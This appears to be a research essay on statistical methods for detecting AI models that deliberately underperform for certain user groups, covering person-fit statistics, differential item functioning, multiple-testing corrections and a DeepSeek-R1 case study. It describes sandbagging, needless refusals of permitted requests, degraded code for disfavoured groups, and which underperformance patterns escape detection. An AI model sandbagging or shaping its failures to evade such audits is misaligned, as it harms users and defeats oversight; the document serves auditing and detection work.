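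Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, measured how user identity affects models' responses to single questions and across whole subjects. They took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, added a new question to the end of each, and gave the result to two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen3. The questions covered medicine, law, government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries. They call a model *sensitive* to an identity on a question if its response differs significantly between groups, and *biased* if the differences across a whole subject run in one direction.

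In some subjects, the models were sensitive to race or gender on more than half of the questions, whereas chance would produce about 5%. Llama 3 responded differently to Black and white users on a little under half of the medical questions. These differences did not fully cancel out, and across all the medical questions the model was more likely to advise Black users to seek care.

These figures probably overstate how often users would notice a difference. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to "yes", which can shift without changing the answer. They also selected the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain. People in different groups may have talked about different topics, which could also affect the next response. The study measured whether answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. Still, it shows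 that an investigator who looks only for an overall direction can miss many differences on individual questions.

A model that deliberately underperforms can also get some questions right that it would otherwise get wrong, which hides part of the loss in its overall score. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to underperform on ten-option multiple-choice questions. The experiment had no user groups. On 500 physics questions, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 27.4% to 16.6% (137 right answers to 83). The paper's percentages imply that it lost about 90 of its original right answers and gained about 36 new ones.

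The gains came from how the model followed the instruction. Across the four subjects, it chose option E or F on 58% of questions, regardless of the right answer. In physics, its accuracy rose by 33 points on questions where E was correct and fell by 23 points where A was correct. An investigator might mistake DIF in both directions for noise, or for proof that nobody had planned to harm the group. Grouping the questions by the position of the right answer would reveal the pattern, but grouping them by subject would hide much of it because the gains and losses would partly cancel out.

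### The person-fit statistic

An investigator has to guess where the harm is to test bundles of items. Person-fit statistics don't require that guess, because they measure how improbable one test-taker's whole pattern of answers is. A strong student who fails easy questions and passes hard ones has an improbable pattern, even if the total score is ordinary.

A popular version is called l_z. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, sets out the formula, which dates from 1985. To apply it to an AI model:

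1. Estimate the difficulty and discrimination of each question from the answers of many other models.
2. Estimate the suspected model's ability from its own answers.
3. Use the IRT formula to calculate P, its chance of a right answer on each question.
4. For each question, calculate (X − P) × log(P/(1 − P)), where X is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Add up the results.
5. Divide by the standard deviation of that sum, which is √(sum of P(1 − P) × [log(P/(1 − P))]²).

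A result near zero is ordinary, and a large negative one means that the pattern is improbable. Here are two invented models that each get three questions right out of six. The questions are equally discriminating, so both models have the same estimated ability:

| Chance of a right answer (P) | Model 1 | Contribution | Model 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | right | 0.22 | wrong | −1.98 |
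| 80% | right | 0.28 | right | 0.28 |
| 70% | right | 0.25 | right | 0.25 |
| 30% | wrong | 0.25 | wrong | 0.25 |
| 20% | wrong | 0.28 | right | −1.11 |
| 10% | wrong | 0.22 | wrong | 0.22 |
| Sum | | 1.50 | | −2.08 |

The standard deviation is 1.34, so l_z is 1.12 for Model 1 and −1.56 for Model 2. Almost two thirds of the difference comes from the one easy question that Model 2 got wrong.

The calculation also shows that l_z would miss a model that withheld only difficult chemistry, because a wrong answer on the hardest question raises l_z. It would also miss a model that did worse on everything in the way a less able model does, because step 2 would give it a lower ability. Matching on total scores hides a loss spread over every task for the same reason. Person-fit would not help with the 1,000 questions above, because they are all equally difficult for the model, so every pattern of answers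 with the same total is equally probable. Even with 1,000 questions of mixed difficulty, failing five that the model had a 90% chance of getting right would lower l_z by only about 0.6.

Setting the threshold is also a problem. If an analyst knew a test-taker's true ability, l_z would follow a standard normal distribution on a long test, and 10% of ordinary test-takers would fall below −1.28. In practice, the analyst estimates ability from the same answers, which makes the answers appear to fit better than they should. Sinharay explains that l_z then varies less than a standard normal variable, even on long tests, so the usual thresholds flag too few people. A corrected version, l_z*, allows for this by dividing by a smaller standard deviation. Analysts can also calculate l_z for many ordinary test-takers and set the threshold from the results.

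A low value can have many causes. *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* mentions guessing, cheating and taking a different approach to the questions. An AI model could also produce an odd pattern because its training data covered one subject better than another. *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* explains that l_z is most sensitive to random answers and less sensitive to patterns such as giving the same response every time. This lower sensitivity matters less for scored multiple-choice tests, because a model that always chooses E will be right or wrong almost at random if the right answers are spread evenly over the options.

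### The sandbagging experiment by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran the published experiment most similar to a psychometric test for targeted sandbagging. They used eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. Five test whether models refuse harmful requests, and the other three cover needless refusals, health-related harm and truthfulness.

The sandbagging experiment used 196 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. A refusal counts as the right answer, so "ability" here means a tendency to refuse. The instruction to be as cautious as possible was worded plainly, as a persona, or with an incentive. It applied to every request, only to the category of harm in which the model was weakest, or only to requests containing a trigger phrase.

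The researchers then calculated l_z for each run, without using the model's normal answers or any label showing which runs were sandbagged. They flagged a run if l_z was −0.87 or lower. They chose this threshold because 10% of 171 ordinary models fell below it. These are the numbers of sandbagging runs flagged:

| Scope of the instruction | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
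| One category of harm | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Requests with the trigger phrase | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Every request | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 11 of 31 (35%) |

The percentages are rough because there were so few runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 75% to 97% for the single-category runs, 21% to 53% for the runs in which the model was cautious about everything, and 49% to 94% for the 8 out of 10 in the incentive column. Still, person-fit clearly detected selective caution much more reliably than general caution. With only 100 requests and the plain wording, it flagged all 11 single-category runs and one of the 11 general ones.

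To catch general caution, the researchers re-estimated each model's ability from 40 requests and flagged the model if the new estimate differed from its historical one by more than a test of that length could explain. This detected 84% of the runs with general caution, including every run with the plain or persona wording that person-fit had missed. General caution raised the estimated ability by a median of 1.69 logits. Selective caution raised it by only 0.24 to 0.35 logits, which is easy to miss with 40 requests. Flagging a run when either the ability check or person-fit flagged it caught 94% to 97% of runs in every scope. This combined rule would also flag more than 10% of honest models, unless the ability check never flagged one that person-fit had passed.

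The results agree with the calculation at the start of this section. A change confined to certain items shows up in the pattern of answers, and a general change shows up in the overall level. The study also shows how many item-level differences an overall score can miss. A 40-item test could not distinguish 41 of the 8,911 pairs of models by ability on any of the eight benchmarks, yet the models in these pairs differed on a median of 1,052 individual items.

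Unlike targeted sandbagging, the experiment involved no user groups, and its models refused more often, which a user can see, instead of giving wrong answers that a user might believe. Their benchmark scores rose as a result. The odd patterns came from models passing items that should have been too hard for them, whereas a model that deliberately underperforms in chemistry would fail items that should be easy for it. The l_z formula penalises both, but the detection rates could be quite different.

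Finally, the models were following a prompt. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that models trained to sandbag might be harder to catch because they could vary their answers more cleverly. Cacioli's results suggest that when models are given a general instruction to underperform, small ones, at least, carry it out rather crudely.

### Adapting the experiment to user groups

A version for user groups would need questions with definite right answers, across many subjects and difficulty levels. The scoring should leave little room for judgement. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from the same models more than once, the scores changed on a median of 2.8% of items on one benchmark, but on 25% of items on TruthfulQA, where the score depended on how similar an answer was to a reference text. That much noise could hide a real difference between users.

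The experimenters would first give the questions to many ordinary models to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination. They should include a bland user biography, since adding any biography can change a model's accuracy. They would then instruct some models to give believable wrong answers to users from the focal country. In some runs the instruction would cover every subject, and in others only chemistry or only a few specific questions. Control runs would use a prompt of similar length that asked for equal treatment.

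Each model would answer every question several times under both identities. This would give the experimenters a normal set of answers from the same model at the same time, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assumed an auditor might lack. The model's ability when it answers reference users can replace the historical record. A fall in estimated ability for focal users would indicate general sandbagging, and a fall in l_z for focal users alone would suggest selective underperformance. Comparing the two values of l_z would also remove the effect of innocent irregularities, such as a weakness in chemistry, because they would affect both.

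When an investigator has the model's answers to both identities, though, comparing them directly, by question and by subject, is probably a better way to find selective sandbagging than person-fit, because it also works for hard questions, which l_z misses. Person-fit would be more useful when the investigator has answers given to only one group, for example from volunteers in the focal country who all ask the model a standard set of questions. The investigator would still need to estimate the difficulty of those questions from other models.

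An analyst who doesn't know which models received which instructions should apply every method to the same answers. Ten runs per condition would be too few to rank the methods. To estimate a detection rate of 90% to within 5 points, the experimenters would need about 140 independent runs per condition. They should then repeat the test on models trained to underperform for focal users, including some trained to fail only hard questions or to spread small losses over many subjects.

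## How often honest models would be flagged

An investigation can flag an honest model in two ways. The first is a false positive, where the model treats both groups alike but chance or a flaw in the analysis creates an apparent gap. In the second, the gap is real but unintended, perhaps because the model learned less from text in one group's language. Careful statistics can make false positives rare, but they don't remove unintended gaps, and larger samples will reveal more of these gaps.

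### Many tests at once

A test at the 5% level flags a difference one time in 20 when none exists. An investigator who compares eight user groups with everyone else on 1,000 items runs 8,000 tests and should expect about 400 false flags from a model that treats all users alike.

Real exams have the same problem. Hope, Adamson and colleagues (2018), in *Using differential item functioning to evaluate potential bias*, tested 2,773 questions from a British postgraduate medical exam, once for DIF by sex and once for DIF by ethnicity. Of these 5,546 tests, 645 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 280 expected by chance. At the 1% level, 217 were significant, compared with about 55 expected. If 55 of those 217 flags came from chance, about one in four was false. The excess over chance means that either some of the DIF was real or the tests flagged questions too readily, but the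 totals don't show which questions were affected.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 8,000 tests, an item is flagged only if its p-value is below 0.05/8,000, or about 0.000006. This limits the chance of any false flag to at most 5%, but an item's gap must exceed 4.5 standard errors instead of 2.0. A real gap that averages three standard errors would pass the ordinary threshold 85% of the time and the corrected one only 6%. None of the 645 results in the medical exam remained significant after a Bonferroni correction.

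The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false flags among all flags, usually to 5%. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit: 0.05 times its position in the list, divided by the number of tests. Here are ten invented tasks:

| Position | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
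| 2 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| 7 to 10 | 0.19 to 0.87 | 0.005 | 0.035 to 0.050 |

The analyst finds the last task whose p-value is within its limit, task 5, and flags it along with every task above it. This includes task 4, whose p-value is just over its own limit. Benjamini-Hochberg flags five tasks, Bonferroni flags two, and an uncorrected analysis would flag six. *Assessing Measurement Invariance With Bifactor IRT Models* applies both Benjamini-Hochberg and Holm's procedure, a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni that would flag the same two tasks here.

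If a model treats the groups alike on every item, any flag is false. Benjamini-Hochberg then produces one or more flags in only 5% of analyses, at least with independent tests, so it protects such a model about as well as Bonferroni does. The two methods differ when some gaps are real. If Benjamini-Hochberg flags 100 tasks, the analyst should expect up to about five of those flags to be false. That is acceptable for a shortlist of tasks to retest with an identity swap, but less acceptable if a regulator intends to publicly name one task as evidence of sabotage. Bonferroni is the safer choice for that purpose.

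*Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* (2010) describes another approach, in which the analyst looks for DIF in a random half of the data and tries to confirm it in the other half. Of 400 false flags from the first half, about ten would reach the 5% level again in the same direction. The analyst still has to correct for multiple tests in the second half, but for 400 tests instead of 8,000.

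### Ability gaps and imperfect matching

These corrections assume that each test has its intended error rate, which may not be true in records of real use. *Type I Error Inflation for Detecting DIF in the Presence of Impact* (DeMars, 2010) gives two reasons why DIF methods can produce extra false positives when the groups differ in ability.

One reason an honest model can be flagged is that people with the same score do not necessarily have the same ability. In the earlier SIBTEST example, with 30 matching tasks, this left focal users 0.3 correct answers behind on ten chemistry tasks even with an honest model, a false gap of 3 percentage points per task.

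The false gap stays the same size as the sample grows, while the standard error shrinks. These are the approximate chances of a significant result at the 5% level if people succeed on the task about half the time and the analyst makes no correction for imperfect matching:

| Users per group | 30 matching tasks (false gap of 3 points) | 120 matching tasks (false gap of 0.9 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 11% | 6% |
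| 3,000 | 64% | 10% |
| 30,000 | almost 100% | 58% |

A longer matching test flags fewer honest models because it measures skill more reliably, but with enough users even the smaller gap that remains becomes statistically significant. Requiring a minimum effect size reduces false flags more. A gap of 3 points is about 0.28 on the ETS scale, well inside class A (negligible), so an analyst who follows the ETS rules would dismiss it however small the p-value.

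The other reason honest models would be flagged is guessing. People who know nothing still get about 25% of four-option questions right, but the two-parameter formula lets the chance of success fall to zero. If the focal group is weaker, more of its members are guessing, which distorts its fitted curve more than the reference group's. The curves then differ even though the item works the same way for both groups. This is a danger with multiple-choice benchmarks, but it matters less for open questions to a chatbot, where a blind guess is rarely right.

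Simulation studies disagree about how much ability gaps matter. Riley (2011), in *Considering Large Group Differences in Ability in DIF Analysis*, simulated a 25-item test with no DIF. The two groups taking it had 250 or 500 people each, and their average abilities differed by up to 3 logits, a very large gap. The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged at most about 5% of items. A simpler test, which compared the item difficulties estimated for each group, flagged more than 5% of items only with 500 people per group and a gap of at least 2.5 logits.

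*Detecting Differential Item Functioning* (Diaz, Brooks and Johanson, 2021) reviews earlier simulations of Mantel-Haenszel. In two of them, false positives rose steadily as the ability gap grew from zero to one standard deviation, but in four others they stayed at or below the intended rate.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers generated their data. Riley used the Rasch model, under which the total score contains all the information about ability. Magis and De Boeck (2014), in *Type I error inflation in DIF identification with Mantel-Haenszel*, produced the inflation by combining an ability gap with items that differed in discrimination. *Item Discrimination and Type I Error* (2012) also associates the inflation with large samples and highly discriminating items, and *Effect of Unequal Variances in Proficiency Distributions on Type-I Error* (2005) notes that easy,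 highly discriminating items are especially prone to it. Chatbot tasks surely differ in discrimination, so Riley's reassuring result is a poor guide to them. Magis and De Boeck found that versions of Mantel-Haenszel that flag only items whose results are outliers avoided the inflation. Like robust scaling, these versions would fail if a model underperformed on most tasks.

The Rasch guarantee also applies only to a total that includes the item under study. Leaving all the chemistry tasks out of the matching score prevents sabotage from contaminating it but introduces error from imperfect matching. Investigators who leave them out should therefore use a method that corrects for unreliable scores, such as SIBTEST, and match on as many everyday tasks as possible.

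False flags are most common when the matching score partly measures something other than the intended trait. *Modified Logistic Regression Approaches to Eliminating the Impact of Response Styles* simulated ten-item rating scales on which one group was more inclined to choose extreme answers. No item had DIF. Standard logistic regression falsely flagged an average of 19% of items when the groups' styles differed moderately and 31% when they differed greatly. It falsely flagged one item 90% of the time and another only 6%. Adjusting for response style cut the first item's rate to 18%. A chatbot company that measured success by users' star ratings could have this problem, because people in some countries may give top marks more readily than people in others. Marking the chatbot's answers right or wrong avoids it.

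An identity swap has none of these matching problems.

### Repeated answers counted as separate people

A swap can still produce false positives if the analyst treats repeated answers as independent evidence. Suppose an honest model gets a question right 80% of the time on average, but trivial details in the user's description, such as a hobby, shift that rate with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. An investigator writes five descriptions for each group and asks the question 200 times with each description, for 1,000 answers per group.

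The usual formula gives a standard error of 1.8 points for the gap between the groups. The true figure is 3.1 points, because each group has only five descriptions and one odd hobby can shift the group's average. A test at the 5% level would wrongly flag this model 26% of the time. Using 50 descriptions per group, with 20 answers for each, keeps the total number of answers the same but lowers the false-positive rate to about 7%. Writing more descriptions is therefore a better use of the budget than collecting more answers to each.

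Studies that use models as test-takers have a similar problem, because many models are near-copies of each other. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analyzed 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, but these included only 869 distinct sets of weights and 50 combinations of model family and size. According to the paper, this is harmless for estimating the items' properties but inflates any figure counted over models. For example, if 300 models did worse for the focal group on some item, they might all be versions of a few originals.

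### A placebo test with students and chatbots

The most direct way to measure how often a method wrongly flags items is to run it on data in which no group difference can exist. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, while comparing students with chatbots. They used a 22-item chemistry test taken by 931 high school students and the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by over 4,800 people. The chatbots were an older and a newer model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each chatbot answered both tests 20 times, and the researchers counted every run as a separate test-taker.

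As a placebo, the researchers replaced the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen students and looked for DIF between them and the other students, repeating this 50 times for each test. On the entrance exam, Mantel-Haenszel falsely flagged most items at least once and a few items in 8% to 10% of the datasets, while logistic regression flagged none. On the chemistry test, logistic regression flagged three items in 16% to 22% of the datasets and rarely flagged the rest.

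Zeinfeld and colleagues' counts support a milder judgement than their conclusion that Mantel-Haenszel is too noisy to rely on alone. On the entrance exam, it produced 67 false flags in 2,000 item tests, or 3.4%, which is below the 5% that a significance test allows. With only 50 datasets, an item or two would reach a false-flag rate of 10% by chance.

The clean result for logistic regression is largely due to the R² threshold. The researchers flagged an item if either of two tests was significant, which by itself would produce false flags almost 10% of the time. They also required R² to rise by at least 0.035, which must have screened out the chance findings. Cichrová and colleagues found that this 2001 threshold would misclassify most items with real DIF. The placebo test did not measure how much real DIF either method missed.

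The three troublesome chemistry items discriminated very weakly. Success on them correlated with the score on the rest of the test at 0.11, 0.08 and 0.04, whereas test developers usually want at least 0.2. The items were also easy, with over 92% of students answering correctly, but two easier ones caused far less trouble. Zeinfeld and colleagues recommend applying logistic regression only to items with a correlation of 0.2 or more. An investigator of chatbot records could do the same, but should calculate the correlation from reference users alone, just as Zeinfeld and colleagues used only students. Otherwise the investigator might exclude a task because the model had sabotaged it for the focal group.

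Unlike the chatbots, the placebo groups came from the same population as the other students, so there was no ability gap. They were also 60 different people, whereas the chatbot group was six models answering repeatedly. The test therefore doesn't measure how often an ability gap or repeated answers from the same models would produce a false flag.

### Checking the direction of a flag

Zeinfeld and colleagues compared students with the real chatbots on two tests. Logistic regression flagged ten items on each test, and Mantel-Haenszel flagged the same 20 but always in the opposite direction. On chemistry item 7, for example, 97% of students and 67% of chatbots answered correctly. Logistic regression labelled the item harder for chatbots, while Mantel-Haenszel labelled it easier for them.

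The Mantel-Haenszel labels for the chemistry test are almost certainly the wrong way round. Zeinfeld and colleagues treat the reversal as a disagreement between the methods, and DIF can point in the opposite direction from the raw gap. But the overall success rates were similar, and a real disagreement would be very unlikely to reverse all 20 items. The mistake is easy to make because some programs divide the reference group's odds by the focal group's and others do the reverse.

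An analyst looking for targeted sandbagging can guard against this mistake by adding an invented item that every reference user gets right and half of the focal users get wrong. If the program reports an advantage for the focal group, the sign of its output is reversed.

### Running a placebo test with shuffled labels

An investigator with chatbot records doesn't need a separate set of people for a placebo test. Shuffling the labels that say which user belongs to which group produces as many placebo datasets as the investigator wants:

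1. Fix the groups, tasks, matching score and thresholds before looking at the results.
2. Within each band of the matching score, shuffle the group labels among users. Keep all of a user's answers together, because one person's answers tend to rise and fall together.
3. Run the whole analysis again, including any purification, and record the number of flags.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
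5. Count the shuffles that produced at least as many flags as the real labels. Add 1 to this count and to the number of shuffles, and divide the first by the second to get a p-value.

Suppose the real labels give 14 flags, and 12 of 1,000 shuffles of those labels give 14 or more. The p-value is then 13/1,001, or about 1.3%, which is fairly good evidence that the groups differ somewhere. Fifty shuffles would be too few, because a method that produced no false flags in 50 shuffles could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 6%.

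Shuffling misses one serious source of error, the hidden ability difference that imperfect matching leaves between the groups. It removes this difference by spreading the more and less able users within each band evenly across both groups. To check for this error, the investigator can fit an IRT model with no DIF but with the real ability gap, simulate answers from it, and run the analysis on those answers.

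Auditors could also repeat the analysis with each of 39 other countries as the focal group. If the countries were otherwise comparable, the suspected country would have the most flags of the 40 by luck one time in 40. Unlike shuffling, this would also show roughly how large innocent differences between countries usually are.

For an identity swap, the analyst should shuffle whole descriptions between the two groups. Ten descriptions can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest possible p-value for a gap in either direction is 2/252, or 0.8%. With three descriptions per group, there are only 20 ways, so the p-value can't fall below 10%, however many answers the analyst collects.

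### Item response theory with few models

IRT can also produce false flags when there are too few test-takers to estimate the items' properties, which is common when the test-takers are models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated answers based on six widely used benchmarks under 18,000 conditions and compared four ways of fitting IRT models. The classical methods could become too slow to run on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable results for individual items and for the ranking of models when there were few models or when their abilities did not follow a bell curve. The abilities of the chatbots studied by Zeinfeld and colleagues did not follow a bell curve, because the old and new models formed two separate clusters.

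*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) reports that Jiang and colleagues found that estimates of items' properties were poor with 30 test-takers. They advise simulating data from one's own fitted model and checking whether the analysis recovers the values used to create the data. Bulut did this with simulated leaderboards in which 27 or 54 coding agents attempted 200 or 500 tasks. The estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones.

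The true difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, so a correlation of 0.96 between estimated and true difficulties leaves a typical error of about 0.4 logits per task. This is about one point on the ETS scale, the boundary between negligible and moderate DIF. The estimates may therefore be too rough to detect DIF in any single task, even if they are good enough to rank tasks by difficulty.

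The choice of fitting method can matter even more. Dhar and colleagues used two methods to estimate their items' discrimination from the same answers, and the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.13. One method pushed the discriminations towards zero. They kept the other and searched for DIF only in difficulty, where the estimates were much more stable.

Layout C is safer in this respect because a popular chatbot has thousands of users. With only a few dozen AI models as test-takers, an investigator should prefer the one-parameter model.

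### Real differences with innocent causes

Dhar and colleagues provide the best evidence of how common innocent differences are, because they compared translations of the same questions across about 100 models. After correcting for multiple tests with Benjamini-Hochberg, they still found DIF relative to English in an average of 48.3% of the tested items from MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and 31.8% of those from MMLU. On MGSM, the share ranged from 34% to 63% across ten languages. These are the results for MMLU:

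| Language | Items with DIF | Average shift in difficulty (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21% | 1.1 |
| French | 22% | 1.1 |
| German | 25% | 1.3 |
| Chinese | 26% | 1.4 |
| Japanese | 27% | 1.4 |
| Swahili | 69% | 2.7 |

On flagged items from the two benchmarks, DIF changed the chance of a correct answer by an average of about 38 percentage points. In MMLU, it affected 45% of science and mathematics items, the most of any subject area, and 24% of humanities items, the least. A chemistry investigation would therefore be in the area where honest models are flagged most often.

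These percentages may be somewhat high. The researchers used the most stable quarter of items as anchors and tested only the rest. If none of the MGSM anchors had DIF, the share for the whole benchmark would be 36%. The models also came from a leaderboard, and if many were near-copies, the standard errors were too small. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may handle Swahili much better. Even so, the differences are too large and too common for chance to be the main explanation. Poor translations and a shortage of Swahili training text are much more likely causes than deliberate underperformance by 100 models.

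If users in the focal country usually write in their own language, an investigator should expect many flags from an honest model. Correcting for multiple tests won't remove them, because the differences are real. Comparing the suspected model with others on the same questions is more useful. Suppose the suspected model loses 40 points on a question when it is in Swahili. If most models lose 38, the translation is probably at fault. If most lose 5, the investigator should find out why the suspected model loses so many more. This comparison would miss a fault that several companies' models had acquired from the same source.

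Subject experts can sometimes identify an innocent cause for a flag. Zeinfeld and colleagues asked two chemistry specialists to examine the items flagged by logistic regression. On item 6, 92% of students and 48% of chatbots answered correctly. The specialists pointed out that items 6 and 7 both depended on reading diagrams of particles in solution, which the chatbots did badly.

Often, though, experts can't explain why a question shows DIF. Hope and colleagues gave ten clinicians the eight exam questions with the largest DIF, without revealing which group had done worse, and none could offer a convincing explanation for any of them. The exam board removed the questions anyway. Likewise, an investigator who can't find an innocent explanation for a gap in a model's answers shouldn't treat that as evidence that the gap is deliberate.

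### What share of flagged models would be guilty

If sandbagging is rare, most of the models that an accurate test flags will still be honest. Suppose 1 in 100 models sandbags against some user group, and a test flags 90% of those models and 10% of honest ones. Among 10,000 models, the test would flag 90 of the 100 that sandbag and 990 of the 9,900 that are honest, so only about 8% of the 1,080 flagged models would be sandbagging. If the test flagged 1% of honest models instead, it would flag 99 of them, and about 48% of all flagged models would be sandbagging.

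Nobody knows how common targeted sandbagging is, so the investigator should try several assumptions. This table gives the share of flagged models that are guilty if the test catches 90% of sandbagging models:

| Models that sandbag | 10% of honest models flagged | 1% flagged | 0.1% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 8% | 47% |

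Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set their person-fit test to flag 10% of ordinary models, which they described as a policy choice about how many genuine models an auditor would re-examine unnecessarily. That rate is reasonable if a flag only leads to a closer look, but it would make a flag a very poor basis for an accusation.

A second test can help if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. In the example with 10% false alarms, an equally accurate second test of the 1,080 flagged models would flag 81 guilty models and 99 honest ones. Guilty models would then make up 45% of those flagged twice. But if a bad translation caused the first flag, a second test with the same translated questions would probably flag the model again. The follow-up should use new questions and, if possible, a different method.

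Unintended performance gaps between user groups make these figures worse. Suppose that 20% of the honest models have such a gap, and that the test detects these gaps as readily as it detects sandbagging. With a 1% false-positive rate for the other honest models, the test would flag about 1,780 models with unintended gaps, 79 with no gap and 90 that sandbag. Fewer than 5% of the flagged models would be sandbagging. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would hardly change that share, because nearly all the flagged honest models would have real gaps.

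## Whether a difference in answers can show purpose

Suppose a model still gives the focal group worse chemistry answers after an investigator has ruled out chance, bad translations and faulty matching. A sceptic can argue that comparing answers will never show whether anyone intended this. Answers favour one explanation over another only if they are more likely under that explanation. A model that withholds chemistry on purpose could give the same wrong answers, at the same rate, as one that accidentally learned to associate a country with poor work. If so, no statistic calculated from those answers could distinguish the two models, however many answers the investigator collected.

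DIF is especially open to this objection because its developers never meant it to identify causes. The statistics flag an item, and people then have to explain why it was flagged.

### What experts can learn from a flagged item

Experts can sometimes explain DIF, as chemistry specialists did when they noticed that chatbots misread diagrams of particles. Often they can't, and ten clinicians failed to explain the exam questions with the largest DIF. Maeda and Lu suggest a reason. In their school tests, words that favoured girls, such as "summarize", tended to appear in writing items. Girls may write better than boys with the same total score, which would mean those boys do better on the rest of the test. Only the writing items show DIF, because there are fewer of them. A reviewer won't find an unfair phrase in these items, since the DIF comes from the mix of skills in the whole test.

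Explanations can also be too easy to find. In one item, Maeda and Lu's method linked the phrase "dog walks" to better results for students without disabilities, and they suggest that some students with disabilities have trouble walking. That is plausible, but the method also picked out "a", "two" and "is", which don't seem to explain anything. Maeda and Lu warn that all these links are only correlations. For example, deleting "read the following story" might not reduce DIF if one group is better at reading stories.

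Sabotage and an overcautious safety filter could both cause flags on a chatbot's answers about toxic compounds. Reviewers may be similarly tempted to assume sabotage if the focal users live in a country hostile to the developer's, so they should also write down the innocent explanations and what each one predicts about questions the investigator has not yet asked.

### Four possible causes

A real gap between user groups could have any of these causes:

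| Cause | Who intended the gap | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own strategic choice | The model | The gap changes when the model has a different incentive or appears to be under test |
| Training meant to produce the gap | The developer | Training data, internal documents or testimony from staff |
| A side effect of other training | Nobody | The gap disappears when someone reverses the other training |
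| An openly stated policy | The company, in public | Published rules that match the gap |

A developer might have an open policy of giving verified chemists fuller answers than anonymous users. DIF would flag the difference, but people could learn of it from the policy without using statistics. The restriction on Fable 5 became an open policy once Anthropic made it visible, although it applied to topics rather than user groups.

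A company could also secretly send focal users to a weaker model, and the answers can help to detect this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared new answers from 16 model services on 500 chosen items with earlier records, and correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. An investigator could use the same method to check whether both user groups are getting the same model. A mismatch would point to a decision by the company, because a model can't normally choose which users it serves.

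### What probably happened with DeepSeek-R1

R1 refused many coding requests for Falun Gong and wrote less secure code for some groups. The two behaviours may have different causes.

CrowdStrike could read the reasoning R1 wrote before its refusals. In one passage, R1 wrote that "Falun Gong is a sensitive group" and that helping "might be against policies". It then wrote that it would focus on the technical question and produced a detailed plan for the task, but its final answer was a one-line refusal. Because CrowdStrike had tested the raw weights, it concluded that the refusal was built in and called it an "intrinsic kill switch".

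In the quoted passage, R1's reasoning led towards helping, but if R1 had refused as part of a strategy, its reasoning should have led towards refusing. The refusal therefore looks much more like a reflex learned in training than a plan. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", which gave DeepSeek a reason to train R1 to avoid sensitive topics. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as a combination of such training and separate filters in the official app. DeepSeek probably intended R1 to avoid discussing Falun Gong, but it may not have intended R1 to refuse the group's programming requests.

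CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train R1 to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment as the cause, in which narrow training leads to bad behaviour on subjects well outside that training. Training R1 to favour the Chinese Communist Party may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative qualities, and those associations may have affected its code.

The quoted reasoning contains no plan to insert security flaws, but this is only weak evidence that there was none. Summerfield and colleagues point out that researchers dispute whether written reasoning reflects how a model reaches its answer. In one experiment they describe, models given a hint often switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

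CrowdStrike's examples of the code fit a general drop in quality better than a deliberately hidden weakness. When R1 wrote payment software for a financial institution in Tibet, it put secret values directly into the code, handled user data insecurely and did not produce valid PHP. The output still included a claim that the code followed PayPal's best practices. Someone planting a hidden weakness would want the program to run, but this code was broken. The rate of flaws was even higher in code for the Islamic State, which also fits a negative association with disfavoured groups, since the Islamic State is not among the groups that the Chinese government has most reason to single out.

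Another example looks more like sabotage. CrowdStrike asked R1 for a website for a Uyghur community, and R1 built a working one with a sign-up form and an administrator's page. However, it left out the checks on who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see sensitive user data. The website had severe flaws every time CrowdStrike repeated the request, while websites for a football fan club had milder ones. A model sabotaging the website might leave out the checks, but so might a careless one, because a website can look finished without them.

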